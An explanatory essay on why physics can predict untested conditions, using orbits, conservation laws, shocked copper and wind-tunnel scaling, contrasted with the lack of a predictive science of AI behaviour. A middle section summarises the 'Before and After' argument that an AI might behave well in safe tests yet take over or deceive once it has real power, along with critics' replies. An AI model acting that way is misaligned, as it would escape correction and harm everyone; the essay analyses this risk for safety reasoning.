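# Why physical sciences can predict untested conditions and the science of AI behaviour cannot yet

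## What it means to predict outside the tested range

Scientists often have to predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tested. Governments that have given up nuclear test explosions still need to know whether a weapon built decades ago would work. Climate scientists estimate how warm the Earth would become if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and engineers design dams to withstand earthquakes rarer than any on record. These predictions are uncertain, sometimes highly so, but people rely on them because well-tested theory connects the untested conditions to measured ones.

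Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They can test a system in the laboratory and watch it in ordinary use, but they also want to know how a more capable system with more freedom to act would behave in situations that no test has reproduced. No settled theory predicts this, and whether the methods of the physical sciences could help depends on why those methods work.

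### Interpolation and extrapolation

A model, in the general scientific sense, is a rule that turns known conditions into a predicted result. Interpolation means predicting results within the range of conditions where the model has been tested, and extrapolation means predicting them outside that range. The orbits of the planets show how much the accuracy of the two can differ.

Mercury orbits the Sun in 0.241 years at 0.387 of the Earth's distance, and the Earth takes 1 year at a distance of 1. Someone who knew only these two planets could draw a straight line through the two points, with a slope of (1 − 0.241) ÷ (1 − 0.387), or about 1.24 years for each additional Earth distance. Venus lies between the two planets, and the line overestimates its orbital period by about 7 percent, which is close enough for many purposes. For Jupiter, which lies beyond both at 5.2, the line predicts a period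 of 1 + 1.24 × 4.2, or about 6.2 years, but the actual period is 11.9 years.

Johannes Kepler published the correct rule in 1619. In these units, the period equals the distance to the power 1.5. The last column below lists the periods this rule gives, which agree with the observed periods.

| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Period from the straight line (years) | Period from Kepler's law (years) |
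|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 37 | 165 |

A better fit does not cure the trouble. A parabola can pass exactly through Mercury, Venus and the Earth, so it fits all three planets perfectly, and it gives Jupiter a year of about 15.3 Earth years. Between Mercury and the Earth, the parabola and the straight line never differ by much more than two weeks. At Jupiter they differ by nine years, and nothing in the data from the inner planets shows which of them is closer to the truth. (Neither is very close.)

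Kepler's law does better because the Sun's gravity governs the motion of every planet and weakens with distance in the same way everywhere, so the relation that holds for Mercury also holds for Neptune. The planets share a regime, meaning a range of conditions within which the same causes dominate a system's behaviour. The Moon is in a different regime because it orbits the Earth, whose gravity is far weaker than the Sun's. Its distance from the Earth is 0.00257 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. For an orbit of that size, Kepler's formula, in the units used above, gives a period of little more than an hour, but the Moon takes 27.3 days.

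In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton argues that no universal rule justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, and that each such inference depends on facts that hold only in a particular domain. A chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271 °C can expect every other sample to melt at that temperature, because pure samples of a chemical element share a melting point. A few samples of wax don't support the same kind of conclusion, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. On Norton's account, the way to judge how risky an extrapolation is is to examine the fact that supports it.

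Collecting more data from the tested conditions does not reduce the error that comes from a shift to new ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes this error from the kind caused by having too few observations, which shrinks as observations accumulate. Removing the error from a shift in conditions typically takes new data, recalibration or explicit knowledge of the domain. Error bars offer limited protection, because most methods for computing them assume that new cases come from the same source as the old. A model can therefore be badly wrong in new conditions and still have a narrow error bar.

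Engineers who simulate machines meet the same limit. In *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026), extrapolation errors generally grew with distance from the sampled conditions, and predictions stayed credible only while the same patterns of motion dominated. When the boundary of that regime is unknown, the paper recommends measuring the errors at a few reserved test points outside the sampled range and fitting a curve to them to estimate the errors further out. It demonstrates this on a closed power cycle that runs on helium and xenon. The method is sensible, but the fitted curve is itself an extrapolation, and it will mislead anyone who applies it past a boundary that the test points did not reach.

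Good theories have limits too. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on AI safety, gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which did not quite account for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the discrepancy, but Einstein's general relativity, in which the Sun's mass curves space and time, later explained it.

### How a neural network is made

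Current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is random at first too.

The first phase of training is text prediction. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one as a list of 12,288 numbers, according to the university lecture slides *How models are made*. The network takes a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

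The loss measures how bad the guess was. For text, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 4.6 if that probability was 1 percent, 0.7 if it was 50 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent.

Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces the loss. For each weight, an algorithm named backpropagation computes how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss:

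new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Training repeats this over billions of words. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a textbook chapter, warns that the word "learning" can mislead, since the process is mechanical optimisation. The chapter also explains that the loss has to be smooth for the procedure to work. Accuracy is not smooth, so engineers minimise a stand-in for it.

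Nobody writes the network's behaviour down as rules. In a small example from the lecture slides, subtracting the list of numbers for "Japan" from the one for "sushi" and adding the one for "Germany" gives a result near "bratwurst". That relation arose because it helped to predict text, and larger abilities can arise in the same way. Another Manning chapter lists classifying, translating and summarising among the things that such models can do, although their general training task is only to predict the next word.

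Post-training then adjusts the weights further to shape how the model behaves as an assistant or agent. Bouchard's *How LLMs Learn* names instruction tuning, which uses example requests with suitable answers, and training on human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. Here too, the developers supply examples and scores, and the optimisation determines the weights.

People in the field sometimes sum this up by saying that language models are "grown, not made". Trott has used the metaphor himself but expresses reservations about it in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, partly because researchers know a good deal about these systems, including what the training rewards. Developers can also read every weight and follow every step of the arithmetic, but they lack a short description of the trained model that would predict its behaviour as Kepler's formula predicts orbits.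 To find out what a model will do in a new situation, they usually have to test it in that situation.

### Before and After

Some situations are too dangerous to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their best-known argument on this. They make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and again in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website. The argument concerns alignment (giving an AI system goals that match its makers' intentions) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

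They argue that researchers must align an AI Before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment must then hold After, when a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to. Any test that people can safely fail takes place Before. The After conditions are a critical regime, where an AI could do harm that nobody could later correct, so its first failure there may be the last. Another difference that matters for behaviour is that an AI in the critical regime has a realistic option of taking over and recognises it, while an AI in a safe test has no such option and, if it judges its position correctly, does not believe that it has one.

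Their example is a co-worker, Bob, whom somebody is considering making dictator of the country. A cautious person might first make Bob mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up or deny him the job. Good behaviour under those conditions is little evidence of what Bob would do if he commanded an army and could intimidate parliament.

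Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a test which deceives an AI into believing it has real power still examines the wrong system, because an AI that falls for fake options is less capable than one that finds real ones. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states and infer what state it would enter if its options were real, but this requires a theory of cognition that would itself be untested in those conditions. The inference becomes harder if the AI builds successors whose internals differ from its own.

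In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argued that the first high-stakes attempt must in some sense depend on a new theory of cognition working the first time, although most theories fail their first real trial. His example was Newtonian mechanics, which would have failed anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

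Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, denies ever meaning that experiments are useless or that anybody could get everything right from pure theory. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a NASA probe launched in 1992. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but they lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced those months. The example supports Yudkowsky's point about novelty and also shows that a strong theory does not guarantee success on a first attempt.

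Critics dispute how much the argument proves. Comments under Yudkowsky's post quote several earlier replies from alignment researchers. Paul Christiano accuses him of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it from failures before then. Sam Marks expects that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that researchers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe. Others object that capability grows in small steps. One commenter concludes that the two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn Before will carry over.

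That seems right, and it makes this a dispute about extrapolation. The Before and After argument shows that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour in the critical regime unless something else connects the two. It does not show that an AI which behaves well in tests will behave badly later, just as Bob may be honest. The critics hope that early failures will provide part of the connection between the tests and the critical regime.

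*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts this problem and argues that it also applies to theorists, whose ideas also come from a world without superintelligence. The essay recommends making results more likely to carry over and reducing how far they have to carry. Developers would test only models slightly more powerful than the last, would ideally not train a new one until they understood why the current one was adequately aligned, and would build defences to limit the damage from failures. Shorter steps help when change is gradual. For example, a straight line fitted to the orbital periods of Mercury and the Earth against their distances from the Sun underestimates Mars's period by 12 percent and Jupiter's by 48 percent. Shorter steps help much less when a single step crosses a boundary between regimes.

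### Three questions for any science that extrapolates

Engineers who run computer simulations have asked directly what could justify a prediction that no observation can yet check. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, hold that agreement between a model and the existing data can never be enough. The models that they trust combine two kinds of component. One is highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, whose validity in the new conditions is not in doubt. The other consists of less reliable rules fitted to measurements, and the modeller may use each of these only within the range where somebody has calibrated and tested it. Three questions follow, and they apply to any science that claims to predict untested conditions:

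1. Which quantities has the science defined, so that different people can measure them and get the same answer?
2. Which laws bind those quantities, in the new conditions as well as the old?
3. How far has anyone checked the fitted parts, and does the prediction stay within that range?

Oliver and colleagues consider a weight hanging on a spring, with a damper that slows its motion as a shock absorber does in a car. The modeller has position measurements for weights of mass 1 and mass 2 and wants to predict the top speed of a weight of mass 5. Mass, position, speed and force are all clearly defined. Newton's second law, that mass times acceleration equals total force, holds for a mass of 5 as well as for a mass of 1. The modeller fits the rules for the two forces to the measurements. The simplest rules make the spring's pull proportional to its stretch and the damper's drag proportional to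 speed, with a constant to fit in each.

The mass of 5 is outside the tested range, but the fitted rules may still be used within theirs, because they depend on stretch and speed. A heavier weight released from the same position moves more slowly and stretches the spring no further. An extrapolation for the whole system can therefore be an interpolation for each of its fitted parts. Much successful prediction in engineering works this way.

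In one version of the case, somebody notices that the damper grows warm as it moves. The heat probably changes the thickness of the fluid inside, so the damper's "constant" changes during the motion, and a value fitted to light weights may not suit a heavy one. The modeller should have included temperature from the start. Oliver and colleagues concede that their procedure cannot catch every omission of this kind. If a system contains a phenomenon that nobody has recognised, and the existing measurements are insensitive to it, the model can pass every check and still give a wrong prediction.

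## Conservation laws and symmetries

Oliver and colleagues trust the conservation of energy in conditions where nobody has made a measurement, as most engineers would. Under a conservation law, nothing creates or destroys a quantity such as mass, energy or momentum (mass times velocity), so the amount inside any region can change only by what crosses the region's boundary. The law applies to all materials, temperatures and speeds, so evidence from one setting counts in all the others. If a machine is meant to give out more energy than it takes in, an engineer can reject even a new design without studying its gears, because every engine, chemical reaction and collision that anyone has measured is evidence against it.

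Conservation laws narrow the possible outcomes but still allow many, and predicting which one will occur requires further knowledge. Energy is conserved whether a boulder stays on a hillside or rolls down and warms the ground where it stops.

### Noether's theorem

For a long time physicists accepted the conservation of energy mainly because observations kept confirming it. Quigg (2019), in *Colloquium*, describes it as a kind of empirical regularity that had no apparent source. The mathematician Emmy Noether (1918) explained it in *Invariant Variation Problems* by proving that every continuous symmetry of the laws of motion has a corresponding conserved quantity. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same, and it is continuous if the change can be as small as one likes, such as moving an experiment any distance along a bench. The theorem covers laws that physicists can derive from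 a single function called a Lagrangian, which include all the theories of the fundamental forces.

Energy is conserved because the laws of nature do not change with time. Suppose gravity were slightly weaker on Sundays. Lifting a 1-kilogram weight by 10 metres might take 97 joules on Sunday, and lowering it on Monday would release 98. Repeating this every week would create an extra joule each time. If gravity is the same on both days, lowering the weight releases only as much energy as lifting it took.

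The algebra is short for a single particle of mass m moving along a line. Its energy E is the energy of motion, ½mv², plus a potential energy V that depends on its position x and perhaps also on the time t. The energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = v × (m dv/dt + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t

The force on the particle is −∂V/∂x, so Newton's second law makes the bracket zero. What remains is ∂V/∂t, the rate at which the potential energy would change even if the particle stood still. If the law of force does not depend on time, this term is zero too and E stays constant. Noether's proof does the same for any equations of motion that come from a Lagrangian. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same in every place, and angular momentum because they are the same in every direction. (Even idealised versions of neural-network training have conserved quantities, though these fix combinations of weights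 and not what the network does.)

By Noether's theorem, anyone who suspects that energy conservation fails inside a reactor of a new design must also suppose that the basic laws there change over time. Many observations bear on whether the laws change. For example, light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago shows the same chemical patterns as light from a laboratory lamp. The theorem assumes this symmetry rather than proving it, and assumed symmetries can be wrong. Most physicists assumed that the laws treat left and right alike until 1957, when experiments with radioactive cobalt showed otherwise. That result did not threaten the conservation of energy or momentum, because mirror reflection is not a continuous symmetry, but it showed that symmetries have to be tested by experiment.

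### Balance equations

To use conservation laws in a calculation, physicists turn them into balances. McQueen (1990), in *Shock Waves in Condensed Media*, derives them by imagining material that flows through a short length of tube. If more mass enters than leaves, the density inside must rise. If the pressure on one side exceeds the pressure on the other, the material must accelerate. For flow in one direction, without friction or the conduction of heat, the balances are:

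mass: ∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0

momentum: ρ (∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x) = −∂P/∂x

energy: dE/dt = −P dV/dt

Here ρ is the density, u the velocity and P the pressure. E is now the internal energy of a kilogram of material (the energy of its heat and compression), and V is the volume of that kilogram, 1/ρ. The energy balance follows a piece of material as it moves, and squeezing the piece adds energy to it.

These three equations are the same for air, water and copper, but they contain four unknowns (ρ, u, P and E). In three dimensions, momentum has three components, so there are five equations and fourteen unknowns: the density, three velocities, the internal energy, six components of stress and three of heat flow. The missing equations have to describe how the particular material responds to squeezing, stretching or heating.

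McQueen calls the conservation equations rigorous. He also adds a term for internal friction, which a shock wave requires, but admits that its only justification is that something has to be there and this term seems to work.

### A shock wave in copper

A shock wave is an abrupt jump in pressure that moves through a material faster than sound travels in the undisturbed material ahead of it. Suppose experimenters fire a copper plate at 2 km/s into an identical copper block at rest. The impact sends a shock into each piece, and by symmetry the metal between the shocks must move at exactly half the plate's speed, 1 km/s. Instruments time the shock in the block at 5.43 km/s. Before impact, the copper has a density of 8.93 g/cm³.

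These numbers and the three balances are enough to find the pressure, density and energy behind the shock. Real shots last microseconds, but the arithmetic is easier for a column of copper with a cross-section of one square metre, long enough for the shock to run for one second.

In that second the shock travels 5.43 km, and the near end of the column moves forward by 1 km. Copper that filled 5.43 km now fills 4.43 km. No mass has disappeared, so

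density = 8.93 × 5.43 ÷ 4.43 = 10.95 g/cm³

The shock has also set 8,930 × 5,430, or about 48.5 million, kilograms of copper moving at 1,000 metres per second. Force is momentum gained per second, so the force on the square metre is 48.5 billion newtons:

pressure = 8,930 × 5,430 × 1,000 = 48.5 billion pascals, or 48.5 GPa

This is about 480,000 times atmospheric pressure. The force pushes the end of the column through 1,000 metres, doing a million joules of work on each kilogram. Half of that is kinetic energy (½ × 1,000²). The other half, 500,000 joules per kilogram, must have gone into heating and compressing the metal.

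The only facts about copper the calculation uses are its starting density and the two speeds, so the same method would work for lead or sandstone. A shock involves five unknowns (two speeds, pressure, density and internal energy), and the three conservation laws determine only three of them, so experimenters have to measure the other two, in this case the speeds. If they know only one speed, they need a measured relation between the two. *The Linear U_S* (Kerley, 2006) shows that the straight line commonly used for this is an empirical fit, not a law.

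*LASL Shock Hugoniot Data* (Marsh, 1980), a compilation from Los Alamos, lists two shots on copper close to this example. In both, the shock moved at 5.442 km/s. The metal behind it moved at 0.995 km/s in one and 1.008 km/s in the other, and the listed pressures are 48.2 and 48.8 GPa. The shots confirm that the example's two speeds occur together in real copper, but they provide little evidence for the conservation laws, because the listed pressures follow from the speeds by the same formula.

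Physicists rely on conservation laws so heavily that they have used them to define high pressures. In a press, pressure is measured as force divided by area, but friction and the yielding of the press's parts make the measurement less accurate as the force grows. *Contributions of Shock-Wave Physics to High-Pressure Standards* (Fritz, 1979) reports that every pressure scale that went above 5 GPa at the time was based, directly or indirectly, on shock measurements. Researchers who squeezed samples between diamonds read the pressure from the glow of a ruby chip, which they had calibrated up to 100 GPa against copper and three other metals whose behaviour was known from shock measurements.

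Applying an exact law still takes assumptions. The formulas above require a steady shock, whose shape does not change as it travels. They also give only the push along the direction of travel. In a liquid, the sideways push would be the same, but solid copper resists changes of shape, so the two can differ. Under one assumption about the metal's strength, Fritz estimated the correction at 4.6 percent at 20 GPa and 1.3 percent at 120 GPa. The uncertainty comes from treating a solid as a fluid, not from momentum conservation.

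### Small models of large objects

Balance equations also show when an experiment on one object can replace an experiment on another. For example, engineers use the Navier–Stokes equation, the momentum balance for a fluid with internal friction, to avoid a risky extrapolation in size when they test small models of aircraft in wind tunnels.

Two effects compete in the flow around a wing. The fluid's inertia tends to keep it moving as it was, and its viscosity (its resistance to shearing, high in honey and low in air) tends to even out differences in speed. For an object of length L in a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ moving at speed v, the inertial effect in each cubic metre scales as ρv²/L and the viscous effect as μv/L². Dividing the first by the second gives the Reynolds number:

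Re = ρvL / μ

If an engineer measures every length in units of L and every speed in units of v, the density, speed, size and viscosity appear in the equation only through the Reynolds number, Re. Two bodies with the same shape and Reynolds number therefore have the same pattern of flow around them, whatever their size. The number also indicates when a flow changes regime. Water from a tap, for example, runs smoothly at a low Reynolds number and becomes turbulent at a higher one.

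The table shows this calculation for a wing 2 metres from front to back and a model one twentieth the size, with the viscosity of air taken as 0.000018 in standard units.

| Test | Length (m) | Speed (m/s) | Air density (kg/m³) | Reynolds number | Speed relative to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size wing | 2 | 50 | 1.2 | 6.7 million | 0.15 |
| Model at the same speed | 0.1 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.33 million | 0.15 |
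| Model at 20 times the speed | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 6.7 million | 2.9 |
| Model in air at 20 atmospheres | 0.1 | 50 | 24 | 6.7 million | 0.15 |

Blowing air over the model at the real wing's speed gives the wrong Reynolds number. Raising the speed enough to correct this makes the flow supersonic, so compression of the air affects the model in a way it does not affect the real wing. Compressing the air beforehand solves both problems because it raises the density twentyfold and hardly changes the viscosity. The German engineer Max Munk designed such a tunnel, the Variable Density Tunnel, for the American aviation research agency NACA in the 1920s.

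Sometimes no experiment can match every ratio. A ship loses energy to both waves and friction. A model at one twenty-fifth scale reproduces the ship's wave pattern at a fifth of the ship's speed, but in water it matches the Reynolds number, which governs friction, only at 25 times the ship's speed. Naval engineers match the waves and correct for the friction with a separate rule fitted to measurements. They at least know which effect their scale model gets wrong, whereas no theory of language model behaviour identifies the ratios a small model would have to share with a large one for the two to behave alike.

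### Where laws hold

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the laws of physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, Michael Scriven read a paper in 1959 that treated most of the laws scientists write down as approximations with a limited range. Nancy Cartwright's *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* goes further. It argues that laws that hold only if other things are equal are false when read literally, and that the scientists who use them know it. Most explanations in science use such laws. For example, Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two bodies from their masses and their distance apart, but the force is different if the bodies also carry electric charge.

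This example does not undermine conservation of momentum, because the law concerns the total force, whatever its sources. But physicists have to list the sources before calculating anything, and in the shock experiments a careless list would have left out the strength of solid copper.

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, sets a weaker requirement for laws. He argues that a relation can support explanations and predictions without being universal, as long as it would still hold if someone intervened to change the conditions within some range. For example, a spring's pull stays proportional to its stretch until someone stretches it too far. Reliability is then a matter of degree, and conservation of energy holds over a far wider range of interventions than the spring rule does. Woodward's account fits engineering practice well, though engineers still have to find out where the range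 ends.

### Theories with known limits

Physicists can calculate where some theories stop being accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* (2003) lists Newton's laws of motion among the principles people once thought were laws of nature. Engineers still use them because they know how large the errors are. Physicists call such a theory an effective theory. It leaves out causes that are negligible under the conditions it covers, and physicists can estimate the size of what it leaves out.

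Newton's formula for the energy of motion is ½mv². Einstein's special relativity gives a different formula, which for speeds below the speed of light, c, equals

½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …)

Newton's answer is the first term, and the second term estimates how far it falls short.

| Speed | Estimated shortfall, ¾(v/c)² | True shortfall, relative to Newton's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s, as in the copper | 8 parts in a trillion | 8 parts in a trillion |
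| A tenth of the speed of light | 0.75% | 0.76% |
| Half the speed of light | 19% | 24% |
| Nine tenths of the speed of light | 61% | 220% |

The estimate is excellent at low speeds and poor near the speed of light, but by then it is so large that anyone who computes it will see there is a problem. Conservation of mass has a similar limit. Energy has mass in relativity, so the 500,000 joules added to each kilogram of shocked copper make it heavier by about 6 parts in a trillion, which is too little to matter in work on shock waves.

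The website of *If Anyone Builds It* has a fuller version of Soares's example of cargo sent at close to the speed of light. In it, he and Yudkowsky imagine that aliens offer humanity great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. Scientists then discover Newtonian mechanics, which succeeds in one field after another, and ask permission to launch. A regulator would have to refuse because of a few small anomalies, mainly the one in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any realistic regulator could do that.

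The estimate in the table would not have helped Newton's followers, because it came from Einstein. The speed of light has no special role in Newton's mechanics, so they had no reason to divide by it. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit is 43 arcseconds a century, or about 8 parts in 100 million of a full circle on each orbit. That is roughly three times (v/c)² for Mercury, as general relativity predicts, but nobody could have recognised the connection before that theory existed. There were even fewer warnings than the example suggests, because it includes the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers first measured in 1919 to test Einstein's prediction.

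A cautious regulator had one plainer argument, that half the speed of light is more than 3,000 times the speed of Mercury, the fastest planet, which moves at about 47 km/s. Newton's supporters had a good reply, because their theory includes a symmetry under which steady motion makes no difference to the laws, so a fast ship should behave like a slow one. Relativity kept that principle but changed the rules for comparing times and distances between the ship and the Earth. Energy and momentum conservation also survived, with new formulas for how each depends on speed. The delivery would therefore have failed even though the scientists' most general principles were sound.

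A physical theory cannot be used to calculate the size of an error whose cause it leaves out, and a long record of success does not show where the theory will start to fail. We can trust Newton's laws for bridges or shocked copper more today than anyone could have in 1850, because a later theory has shown that their errors in these cases are tiny.

The example understates what physicists could test at the time. Before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, the German physicist Walter Kaufmann had measured fast electrons from radium and found that they became harder to deflect as their speed approached that of light, as if their mass were growing. A small, harmless experiment could therefore reach the speeds that would have ruined the delivery. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI researchers have no equivalent experiment, because all their safe tests take place Before.

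## Constitutive relations and separable physics

The shock calculation for copper worked because experimenters had measured two speeds. Engineers designing something new have to predict such quantities, and the conservation laws alone are not enough to do so. The nine equations still missing in three dimensions have to describe the material.

A constitutive relation is a measured rule for how a particular material responds. The table lists four simple ones. Strain is the fraction by which a material stretches, and an equation of state links pressure to density and internal energy.

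| Relation | Formula | Measured constant | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooke's law | stress = stiffness × strain | stiffness, about 200 GPa for steel | when the metal bends permanently |
| Newton's law of viscosity | shear stress = viscosity × velocity gradient | viscosity, about 0.001 Pa·s for water | in paint or ketchup, which thin when stirred |
| Fourier's law | heat flow = −conductivity × temperature gradient | conductivity, about 400 W/(m·K) for copper | in extremely thin films |
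| Equation of state of a dilute gas | pressure = (γ − 1) × density × energy per kilogram | γ, about 1.4 for air | when the gas is close to condensing |

Closure is the wider term for any approximate rule that stands in for processes a model does not compute from first principles, such as a formula for air drag. Each closure has a domain of calibration, the range of conditions over which modellers have fitted and checked it. Hills and Dowding (2005), in *Statistical Validation of Engineering and Scientific Models*, attribute most of the risk of extrapolation to closures. When engineers apply a model based on conservation laws to a new case, they can rely on the laws, and the uncertainty comes from the closures, the initial and boundary conditions, and the numerical approximations.

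### Copper beyond the straight line

For copper, a straight line supplies the missing relation:

shock speed = 3.94 + 1.49 × particle speed (in km/s)

The particle speed is the speed of the metal behind the shock. *One-dimensional moving window atomistic framework to model long-time shock wave propagation* (2020) gives these constants as the measured values for ordinary copper, which consists of many small crystals. With the line, an engineer needs only the speed of the plate to calculate the pressure. An impact at 2 km/s gives a particle speed of 1 km/s and a shock speed of 5.43 km/s, as before. An impact at 4 km/s gives a particle speed of 2 km/s and a shock speed of 6.92 km/s. The momentum balance then gives a pressure of 8,930 × 6,920 × 2,000 pascals, or 124 GPa.

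Chau, Stölken and colleagues (2010) tested a prediction from atom-by-atom simulations that the direction of a shock through a copper crystal matters. In shots below 66 GPa along three crystal directions, the results were nearly identical to one another and to those for ordinary copper. The first impact, at 48.5 GPa, is within that range.

The line fits well partly because, as Kerley points out, shock speed is itself the sum of particle speed and the speed at which the shock outruns the metal behind it. If the shock always outran the metal by 3.94 km/s, a graph of shock speed against particle speed would be a straight line with a slope of 1. Copper's slope is 1.49, and only the 0.49 above 1 shows how copper stiffens under pressure. When Kerley plotted the difference between the two speeds instead, copper's data curved. Copper was not among the elements in which he found generally linear behaviour,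 which were only 15 of the 75 with data.

The line also has an implausible consequence. By the mass balance, the shock multiplies the density by

(3.94 + 1.49u) ÷ (3.94 + 0.49u)

where u is the particle speed. As u grows, this ratio approaches 1.49 ÷ 0.49, or 3.04, so no single shock could ever compress copper more than about threefold. At extreme pressures, however, every material behaves like an ideal gas, for which the limit is fourfold. The line therefore has to fail somewhere, although nothing in the low-pressure data shows where.

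A phase change is one place where such lines fail. Copper melts behind the shock at particle speeds between 2.7 and 3.3 km/s (about 190 to 260 GPa). Melting raises the shock speed slightly, and the slope is lower in the liquid. Extending the line for solid copper into the liquid would give a small error at first and a larger one at higher particle speeds. *Validation of the copper equation of state via shock loading experiments* (2025) uses separate equations for the solid and the liquid. Its experiments also show that the line holds only for copper that starts out fully dense, since copper powder follows a different curve for each starting density.

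Iron is a worse case because at about 13 GPa its atoms rearrange into a denser crystal, and the metal compresses more easily during the change. A single shock can then split into two that travel at different speeds, so formulas that assume one steady shock no longer apply. A line fitted to iron data below 13 GPa overestimates the shock speed at higher pressures.

A closure with more physics in it can extrapolate better than a fitted line, as the case of aluminium shows. Its measured shock speed rose nearly linearly with particle speed up to 6 km/s, and data beyond that were sparse. Measurements published in 2003 showed that the shock speed falls below the line at higher particle speeds. A theoretical equation of state from 1987 reproduces both the nearly linear range and the drop below the line.

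### What general principles settle in advance

General principles rule out many conceivable constitutive relations before anyone measures anything. Under the second law of thermodynamics, for example, heat does not flow from a cold body to a hot one unless something drives it, so the conductivity in Fourier's law cannot be negative.

The second law also fixes the sign of viscosity. In the friction term that McQueen adds to the energy balance, each cubic metre of material turns motion into heat at the rate

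viscosity × (velocity gradient)²

The square is never negative, so friction heats the material only if the viscosity is positive. If the viscosity were negative, a cup of tea could swirl faster and faster by turning its own heat into motion, which the second law forbids. The law does not determine the size of the viscosity, which is thousands of times greater for honey than for water.

Another principle is that a material's response does not depend on who observes it. Water that has been turning with a bucket for a long time moves at different speeds in different places, but no layer slides over another, and an observer turning with the bucket sees the water at rest. The formula for friction must therefore depend only on changes of shape or volume, not on rotation.

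This greatly reduces how much experimenters have to measure. Each of the six components of stress could depend on nine velocity gradients, so the most general proportional relation has 54 constants. Removing rotation leaves 36. If the fluid also behaves the same in every direction, only two remain, one for changes of shape and one for changes of volume. Experimenters must measure those two and check that stress is proportional to the velocity gradient, because no principle guarantees it.

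### Familiar parts in a new situation

Oliver and colleagues use this division between laws and closures to explain when an extrapolation is justified. They write a model as two statements:

R(u, τ; r) = 0

τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ)

The first statement is the reliable theory. In the spring example, it is Newton's second law, where u is the motion of the weight and r describes the whole situation. The theory does not specify the forces τ. The second statement is the closure, which estimates these forces with fitted constants θ under its own conditions s. The argument depends on the difference between r and s, since r includes the mass but s does not.

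With a spring constant of 3 and a damping constant of 0.8, close to the values in the example, the top speed is 5.0 for a mass of 1, 3.9 for a mass of 2 and 2.7 for a mass of 5. The heavy weight therefore never moves the damper faster than the light ones did. Drawing a straight line through the first two top speeds, without using the physics, would predict 0.4 for the mass of 5.

After a calculation, modellers can check whether it stayed within the domain of calibration. For a building under a new load, they look up the strain and temperature at each point in the computed solution and compare them with the range covered by tests of the steel. They also have to check that the earlier experiments were sensitive to whatever the prediction depends on, because a closure used within its range may still contain a constant that no measurement has determined.

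An example in *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), part of a US National Research Council report on how far to trust computer models, shows that the range relevant to a prediction is not always the obvious one. Experimenters have timed a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and they want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. Both the ball and the height are new, but air drag depends on speed. With a typical drag coefficient of 0.5, a baseball dropped from 60 metres and a softball dropped from 100 metres both land at roughly 27 metres per second, so the prediction involves hardly any extrapolation in speed. The softball's size and density also lie among those of the tested balls, though its surface may differ, and the council leaves open how much uncertainty to add for that.

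The council also tries a model that ignores air drag and adds a correction proportional to the height of the fall. The correction makes the model fit the known drops better, but the council trusts it less for higher drops because it does not come from physics.

Oliver and colleagues test their procedure on the spring. They simulated the measurements with a damper whose fluid heats up, then asked what a modeller could justify with different amounts of knowledge. A modeller who believes that damping is constant fits the data for a mass of 1 and gets a curve that looks good. But the measurement error is only 0.01, which makes several of the positions implausible under this model, with scores of about one in a million or less. They reject the model even though its errors are small, because nothing indicates how large the errors would be for a mass of 5.

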